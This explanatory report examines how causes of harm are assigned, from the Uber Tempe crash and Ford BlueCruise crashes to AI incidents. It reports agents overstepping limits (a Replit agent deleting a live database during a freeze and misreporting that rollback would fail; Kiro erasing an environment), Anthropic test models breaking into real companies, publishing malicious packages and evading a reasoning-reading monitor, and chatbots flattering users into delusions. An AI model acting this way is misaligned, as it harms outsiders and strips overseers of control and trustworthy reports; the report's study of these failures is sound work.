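Anyone could see what was wrong with Grok's posts. The routing bug affected some requests intermittently, and at first it looked like ordinary variation. The effect of the brevity instruction was also subtle, but Anthropic's engineers were already looking for the cause of complaints when the company introduced it.

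### The death in Tempe

Companies that investigate themselves also decide how far to look. Congress requires the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, to investigate transport accidents and determine their probable causes. The NTSB publishes its findings but does not assign blame, and the law bars using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Its most detailed study of a death involving AI is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

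On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while one employee supervised from behind the wheel. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or response |
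|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
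| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown that she was moving steadily across the road. Each time the software discarded them, it had only her latest position and could not work out her direction.

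Uber had also deliberately delayed and limited emergency braking. It worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second for the supervisor to act or for a safer path to emerge. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. At 43 miles per hour, or 19.3 metres per second, stopping at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres (v²/2a). When the software recognised the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left. The system also limited how abruptly braking could build up, which made the real stopping distance longer.

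The system reported no faults during the trip. Like the Mars lander, it did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong for the situation.

Volvo had fitted the car with emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it while driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds ahead and stopped in time.

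The supervisor could probably have prevented the death as well. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse, but police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. In-car video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. In a test at the scene, an officer could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away.

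The NTSB named the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

That list does not include the software, although the simulations suggest that different software would have saved her. The board reasoned that an experimental system will have limitations, so safety depends on the protections around it. Uber had removed several of these protections. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager. It recorded its operators on video but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed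 this operator's recordings before the crash.

By the counterfactual test, the crash had at least three root causes, since attentive supervision, Volvo's braking or better software would each probably have prevented the death. The NTSB named only the lack of attentive supervision as the probable cause, based on a judgement about who was responsible for the driving task, which the test cannot determine. The NTSB's recommendations to Uber, Arizona, federal regulators and an association of state vehicle administrators covered safety management, permits and plans for inattentive operators. Someone who read only the probable cause might have concluded that replacing the operator was enough.

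Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber restored the second crew member, monitored operators' attention in real time, ended the one-second delay and kept objects' histories when their labels changed. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. This local change fixed an interaction between two systems that both companies had regarded as incompatible.

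### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

In March 2026 the NTSB completed an investigation of two 2024 crashes that killed three people. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), concerns BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In San Antonio and then in Philadelphia, Ford cars travelling at more than 70 miles per hour hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

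Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 miles per hour, because sensors at long range can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car. The owner's manual did not mention this. A separate emergency braking system could react to stationary vehicles, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to detect them with enough confidence to act in conditions like these.

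The design therefore depended on an attentive driver, and a camera monitored where the driver was looking. It warned the driver after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If a one-second glance is enough, a driver can look away for four seconds, look up for one and keep repeating this without a warning. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel about 134 metres in each four seconds of looking away. The camera also could not distinguish watching the road from watching a phone held in front of it.

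In both cases the NTSB put driver error first. The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too much on the system. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone. This time the board also listed technology among the contributing causes. In San Antonio it cited the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle. In Philadelphia it cited Ford's poor integration of speed control, which let the car travel about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone.

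Here, too, the danger came from how the parts interacted. Cruise control that ignores stationary cars is tolerable if the driver is watching, and a lenient driver-monitoring camera matters less if the car can stop by itself. The NTSB recommended changes to the parts, including a monitor that adds up short glances, and asked federal authorities for guidelines on how such systems should work together.

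Even with legal authority, investigators could not get data that the cars had never recorded. None of the recorders stored whether the speed-limit feature was on or what limit it had detected, and no federal rule requires cars to keep records of partial automation. An independent board also depends on the companies it investigates. Uber supplied the sensor data for the Tempe inquiry, and an early NTSB notice shows that Ford was a formal party to the San Antonio inquiry.

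### What companies choose to publish

AI companies have more freedom over what they disclose. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it does not typically share so much technical detail. Willison quotes that passage and approves of the detail Anthropic did give, while Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, called the same post the minimum level of transparency. For comparison, the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents on the Uber crash before it voted on a cause, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

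Anthropic also had a reputation to defend. Some users suspected it of secretly weakening its models to save money, which it denied in both of its accounts. This motive is no reason to doubt the bugs, which Anthropic described with dates, affected models and mechanisms, but the company was responding to the accusation it most wanted to rebut. OpenAI's admissions about its launch decision went further than most, but the role of return rates came out only in interviews with employees.

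Published postmortems probably overstate how often there is a single repairable cause, because a company can present a patch as resolving the matter, whereas an account without one draws more complaints. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), OpenAI's report on complaints that its coding agent Codex had deteriorated, is an exception. The team found no large problem that would explain a steady decline. It blamed a combination of changes in behaviour over time, some encouraged by new features, and several smaller faults.

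Even that conclusion may have been premature. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer who writes as johnzfitch, traced another fault to a security change that ran whenever Codex started. The change first reached users on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its report. The developer reported the cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed within days. This is the developer's own account, and it does not establish how many of the original complaints the fault explains. Still, investigators who blame a combination of small causes may not have found a larger one yet.

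Rollbacks add to the uncertainty. BoundaryML (2025), drawing lessons from Anthropic's bugs, advises engineers to roll back immediately and investigate later. This is plainly right for users, but once complaints stop, a company has less reason to investigate, especially if that means training several versions of a model. Deleting a line from a prompt and rerunning the tests is much cheaper. Investigators may therefore identify software causes more precisely than training causes because software causes are cheaper to isolate. OpenAI published its longer account only four days after starting its rollback, and described the causes as an early assessment. By comparison, the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash and about two years to investigate the Ford crashes.

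The patch a company names can also turn out to be inadequate. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, told the US road safety regulator NHTSA that by 17 November 2025 it had finished updating software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a review of that repair in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update. The review has reached no finding, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Outsiders cannot tell whether the repair made such incidents rarer without the total number of incidents, which the regulator has not disclosed, and the distance driven before and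 after the update.

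## When an AI agent does damage, does the fault lie in the model or in its deployment?

The NTSB left the car's software off its list of causes in Tempe because it held that the safety of an experimental system depends on the protections around it. AI agents raise the same issue. Someone may catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already deleted a file or changed a live system by the time anyone notices its mistake. The damage depends on both what the model does and the permissions and oversight it is deployed with.

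### 695 incidents involving agents

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's configuration shapes its failures more often than the model's competence does. They started with 3,754 records, 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They looked up incidents involving 98 agent products, added those that the databases had tagged "agentic", and searched titles for "agent" and "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They kept 695 of these, excluding 135 that did not involve a real agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

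The search missed some eligible incidents. The researchers screened 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found that 23 qualified. If that sample is representative, about 228 incidents are missing, roughly a quarter of all eligible incidents.

The study's definition of an agent is broad enough to cover Alexa, companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot, so the researchers recorded how autonomously each system was acting when it failed. In 453 incidents (65%), autonomy was low, meaning the user took part at each step. In 242 (35%), it was high, meaning the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. The researchers then sorted the failures into 12 modes, and one incident can have several.

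| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | | |
| Users do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Users cannot tell where information comes from | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Users cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
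| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | | |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People see the problem but have no time to act | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or put right the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | | |
| The agent's behaviour drifts | 56 | 43 | 13 |
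| Permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Users become dependent on the agent | 54 | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but according to Wang and colleagues, greater autonomy changes how much a user can see, stop and undo. One user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until it had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's temporary files, erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

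In each case, a different configuration could have limited the damage even if the model had made the same mistake. For example, the agent might have listed the files first or moved them to a recycle bin.

High- and low-autonomy incidents in the table differ most sharply in how often people saw a problem but had no time to act. This happened in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones. In one such incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The researchers draw no conclusions from such differences because their counts depend on which failures became public.

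The study also does not test its central claim, that the same model on the same task can fail differently in different configurations. It compares separate incidents, which involved different models and tasks. The argument is about settings such as approvals, permissions and background work, but incident reports seldom give consistent details of these, so the researchers could distinguish only two levels of autonomy.

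The study cannot show how common interaction failures are either, because it included only those failures. Although 695 incidents passed the last criterion and 68 did not, this does not show that 91% of agent failures arise in interaction, because the category is very wide. It includes ChatGPT inventing newspaper articles, a fault that a test of the model alone would reveal. Many of the 695 are therefore not interaction effects in the strict sense.

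### Two deletions

Two of these incidents look alike, but the companies explained them in opposite ways. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a company founder. According to press reports collected by Wang and colleagues, it did so despite an explicit freeze on changes and repeated instructions to leave everything alone. The agent afterwards wrote that it had acted without permission.

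The agent's confession is weak evidence of what caused the incident. When asked about its conduct, a model generates a plausible account from the record available to it, and that account can be wrong. The agent had also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but a rollback restored the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. In effect, Replit accepted that its product had given the agent too much access. The freeze had existed only as text in a prompt, and nothing in the software enforced it. Wang and colleagues point out that a model weighs such text against its other instructions.

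In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned the company's own agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. AWS normally required two people to approve changes to live systems, but Kiro had inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that rule.

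The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, reported the outage in February 2026 and called it at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools. Amazon disputed the report and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage had affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and denied that a second event had affected AWS. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

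| | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's action | Ran destructive commands during a freeze | Deleted and recreated an environment to fix a bug |
| Permissions | Could change the live database during development work | Inherited an engineer's elevated access |
| Missing safeguard | No software enforced the freeze | The two-person rule did not stop the agent |
| Press account | The agent ignored repeated instructions | Amazon's AI tool caused an outage |
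| Company's account | The product should have made this impossible | A user had misconfigured the access controls |

Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, so the agent's broad access was a root cause. The agent's choice may have been another, since an engineer with the same access might have fixed the bug without deleting anything. To find out, Amazon would have to give Kiro the same task and access many times and compare the results with those of other agents or people. Amazon mentioned no such test in its public reply. It also sells Kiro to other companies, which gave it a reason to prefer an explanation about access.

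The main repairs both companies announced were to permissions and approvals. Those were probably the quickest things to change, but how easily a cause can be fixed is poor evidence of how much it contributed.

### Three security tests and a first verdict

Anthropic ran tests of this kind after its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The break-ins harmed outsiders, although they happened during pre-release testing, when the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products.

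On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, nine days later, described the result in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each of the three incidents began with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the exercises, had left internet access open.

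Three models got out in three different ways:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs, copying user data and, in at least one run, altering it.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
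- **An internal research model** lost contact with its assigned target, broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised the company as real.

Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings around a model in a test, and alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developer intends. Anthropic reasoned that the models had been told something false about their surroundings, were arguably reasonable to believe it, and had kept to the assigned task. It was also reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

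This first account was mainly about operations, but in it Anthropic also criticised the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package, whatever the model believed. By 31 August, Anthropic was giving more weight to alignment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to two alignment problems as well as a failure of operational security. It conceded that the tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

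Anthropic published the full reassessment on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It also named the two problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

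Anthropic also withdrew part of its earlier argument. It had inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote while working, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims from that evidence.

### What happened when the evidence changed

Anthropic ran a counterfactual test of its first explanation. It cut the transcripts at chosen points, edited what the model had just seen, let it continue from there many times, and compared the rates of its behavior. If a false belief was the whole cause, evidence that the target was real should have stopped the attack.

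| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | Mentions that it may be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acts as often as before, in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | An unambiguous statement that the system is on the public internet | Never publishes the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Still engages the company in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% |
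| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Engages in 23%, mostly only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | Engages in none |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Backs off in none, compared with 5.5% |
| Research model | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the company is real | Backs off in all |

For Mythos 5, the false-belief explanation is only partly right. Moderate evidence changed what the model wrote but not what it did, and only an explicit statement stopped it. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

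Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of output from the incident on its own, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion at only three points, about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly, but after hours of work on the task it seldom did.

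The results for Opus 4.7 point to a different cause. The model had already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and it attacked much less often once the transcript contradicted that assumption. A sentence in the original prompt saying which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented this incident, even with open internet access.

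When Anthropic restarted the research model at the moment it had decided to stop, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original run had been lucky. This undermines one of the reasons Anthropic gave for optimism in July, when the model's decision to stop had looked like a sign that newer models behave better.

The harness also made it hard for the models to give up. When Anthropic offered the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task after accidentally making the target unreachable, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times and, between attempts, broke into a third party's machine.

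Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder about scope was the last thing in the transcript, but in 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's earlier actions create a kind of momentum, which may also explain some of the biased reasoning.

These experiments have limits. The reruns start partway through a transcript, so the model may be continuing a pattern already there. Another model simulated some of the later responses, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between conditions more than the percentages themselves.

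### Other models in the same situation

The reruns changed the model's surroundings but not the model. Anthropic also ran different models through the same simulated exercise, which they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
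|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33% |
| Opus 5 (newer) | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The surroundings cannot explain the whole of a difference between 12% and 82%. Some of the cause must lie in the models.

The percentages do not show how often these models would do harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear limits occur in practice. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was fake, which it was. Their conclusion was justified if something in the simulation revealed this, such as messages that a person would not have written. It is still worrying that they treated that conclusion as permission, because a model that mistook a real system for a fake one would presumably do the same.

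A second simulation gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6. So Mythos 5 stands out in the security exercise, but it was not the only model to act recklessly.

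### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of the training episodes it examined, for example when a model decided that a shortcut technically followed the rules. The rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding the habit. Many training exercises are simulations, so models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure, but Anthropic has not shown that this explains the incident.

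Anthropic found one decision that probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on some impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only by accepting failure. The second did not practise on these tasks, and training also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now regards removing the impossible tasks as a mistake.

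A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with a wider set of such exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from 5.2 to about 2.8. The finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1. OpenAI would have needed a similarly expensive comparison to separate the causes of the flattery in its update. The experiment shows that more of this training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show what caused the bias.

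It also complicates the idea of a fault "in the model". The disposition is in the weights partly because a company preferred the version its staff found more usable.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company whose models and tests were at fault. The company had agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The investigation was initially meant to last eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, is separate from that investigation. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, so it cannot be used to confirm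 or refute the account of the incidents.

The best outside evidence comes from a July 2026 incident with Mythos 5 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this time the internet access was deliberate, as was then AISI's standard practice, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

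UK AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. If Mythos 5's 43 runs are among the 122, it took such action in 9 of them (21%), while the other models together did so in 1 of 79 (about 1%). The models may have differed in ability as well as restraint, so recklessness may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was unusual.

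UK AISI attributed the incident only partly to the model. In a statement quoted by The Record, it accepted that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had to some degree enabled the incident. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats security and alignment as separate contributions to the incident, which it reports did no real-world harm.

Its researchers then reproduced the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behaviour, so a peculiarity of Irregular's exercises is unlikely to explain it.

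### Two conditions, each necessary

The four incidents at Anthropic each had two joint causes, an open route to the internet and a model that kept going when it should have stopped. Removing either one would have prevented the damage, and neither would have caused it alone.

| | Model stops or stays within scope | Model presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Network sealed** | No damage | Reckless acts against fictional targets |
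| **Network open** | No damage | Damage to outsiders |

Neither an open network nor a reckless model was enough on its own to cause damage. In 34 of AISI's 43 runs, Mythos 5 had a live connection but took no unsanctioned action. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs without affecting anyone.

This is why Anthropic can find serious misalignment and still believe that the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. The models did all the damage through the open connection. Without it, they might have reasoned just as badly, but they would have reached only the exercise's fictional organisations. The flaw in Mythos 5 would have remained and might have surfaced elsewhere, as it did at AISI.

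Isolation prevents damage only as long as the model cannot get out. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The Claude models did not have to break anything to get out. A more capable model in a weaker enclosure might do damage even if its operators configured everything as planned.

Joint causation also makes it impossible to divide the blame by percentages. Closing the network would have prevented all of the damage, and so would a model that stopped in time. By that measure, each accounts for 100% and the shares add up to 200%. If a codebook allows only one cause per incident, coders have to choose between them. A coder with only the July account would probably have chosen deployment, and one who read mainly about biased reasoning and recklessness would have chosen the model. In September, Anthropic kept its finding about the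 harness and added a second cause.

Its wording could still mislead such a coder, because Anthropic calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" even though the models' own actions were closer to the harm in the causal chain.

Some observers still prefer a single cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* locates the problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because one partner built all four exercises. That is a good reason to inspect the partner's work. But Anthropic found the incidents by searching for runs with internet access, so every case it found was bound to have an open network. The presence of an open network in every case therefore can't show that other factors were unimportant.

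Counting only two causes is also a simplification, because by the same counterfactual test, changing any of several other conditions could have prevented at least one incident. A clear prohibition would have stopped Opus 4.7, and a working exit would probably have kept the research model from looking for new targets. Anthropic found that the filters in one of its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

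The conditions were also not independent of one another, because the flaw in the model weakened one of the protections meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors checks transcripts after the fact, including the model's reasoning, for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated assertions that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

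## Which harms arise only between users, platforms and models?

Among the strongest candidates for interaction effects are long conversations in which chatbot users came to believe that they had made a scientific breakthrough or woken a conscious machine. Many of the messages that led them there look harmless on their own. These conversations may contain no single action that did the damage, whereas the transcript of Mythos 5 publishing its malicious package does. Another candidate is the wave of sexualized image edits on X around January 2026, in which users requested the pictures, Grok made them and the platform displayed them.

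### A death after months of conversation

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after several months in a close relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. Jiao and colleagues list two contributing weaknesses in the service: it had no procedure for directing users to crisis help when they showed signs of self-harm, and it let a minor have emotionally intimate conversations. Character.AI later announced that it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18 (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*).

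*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) warns that these facts do not establish that the chatbot caused his death, and gives the same warning about another suicide that followed weeks or months of intensive use of a companion chatbot. Nobody can test whether he would have lived if the chatbot had referred him to help, or if he had never used it, so researchers have studied the process that might connect such conversations to harm.

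### The proposed loop

Much of this research concerns delusions. The press often writes of "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognised diagnosis and that nobody has yet established a causal link. The proposed mechanism is a loop:

1. The user tells the chatbot about a fear, a grand theory or a suspicion that it is conscious.
2. The model affirms the idea and often makes it sound more important.
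3. The exchange stays in the text that the model processes before each reply, and a memory feature may carry parts of it into later conversations. The next reply therefore builds on the affirmed version.
4. The user returns more convinced and discloses more, which gives the model more to affirm.

In such a loop, replies that are weak on their own can have a strong effect together. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user starts undecided between two hypotheses. Each fact is 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so a single fact moves the user only from 50% to 60%. If ten facts in a row point the same way, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the user is 98% sure. A flattering chatbot favours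 facts that suit the user's current view instead of reporting facts on both sides, and this selection can make even an ideal reasoner increasingly certain of something false.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

The simulation shows that the loop is possible, but not that it occurs in real people. The most detailed evidence about real users comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues, who collected 391,562 messages from 19 people. All 19 had reported psychological harm from chatbots, and many belonged to a support group. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately with those of human reviewers (κ = 0.57).

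The logs contain most of the steps in the loop. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots flattered them in more than 70% of replies and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, though this may be because users who were already attached talked for longer.

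Users wrote 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in about 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. A reviewer could have caught the plainly dangerous replies in that 10% by reading each one on its own.

Without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell from the logs whether people who came to no harm received less flattery. Nor can they tell how common such cases are. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Citing OpenAI's published figures, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that even a tiny share of chatbot users can amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

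Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same logs to test whether users and chatbots influence each other, or whether users bring their delusions with them and chatbots merely echo them, as earlier patients incorporated radio and television into theirs. In the researchers' statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion adds to a running total, which fades with every turn. A higher total raises the odds that later messages will also endorse a delusion.

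| Influence | Turns until half has faded | Average multiplication of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 |

A user's delusional message has the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect fades within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker at first but lasts longer. When the researchers removed the chatbot's effect on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the chat logs significantly worse, which supports the idea of a feedback loop between user and chatbot.

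This evidence is about timing, which cannot prove a cause on its own. If a user is entering a manic episode, for example, both sides of the conversation may become more delusional for reasons that don't appear in the messages. With 390,447 messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant. Mehta and colleagues did not run an experiment, because provoking delusions in people would be unethical.

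### Trials with ordinary users

Researchers can ethically run trials on milder outcomes, such as loneliness and attachment. In the best-known trial, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that participants who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less.

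That finding may only reflect lonely people chatting for longer, because the researchers did not randomize the time people spent. They randomly assigned the form of the chatbot (text or one of two voices) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The results for conversation type were mixed. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

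In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make its behaviour towards users more or less relationship-seeking. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 talked to it once.

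Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions increased people's distress at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the versions that avoided relationships. They also raised people's desire for future AI companionship by nearly 6 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that desire a month later. This fits with attachment building through repetition, although any effect of a single conversation could also have faded during the month.

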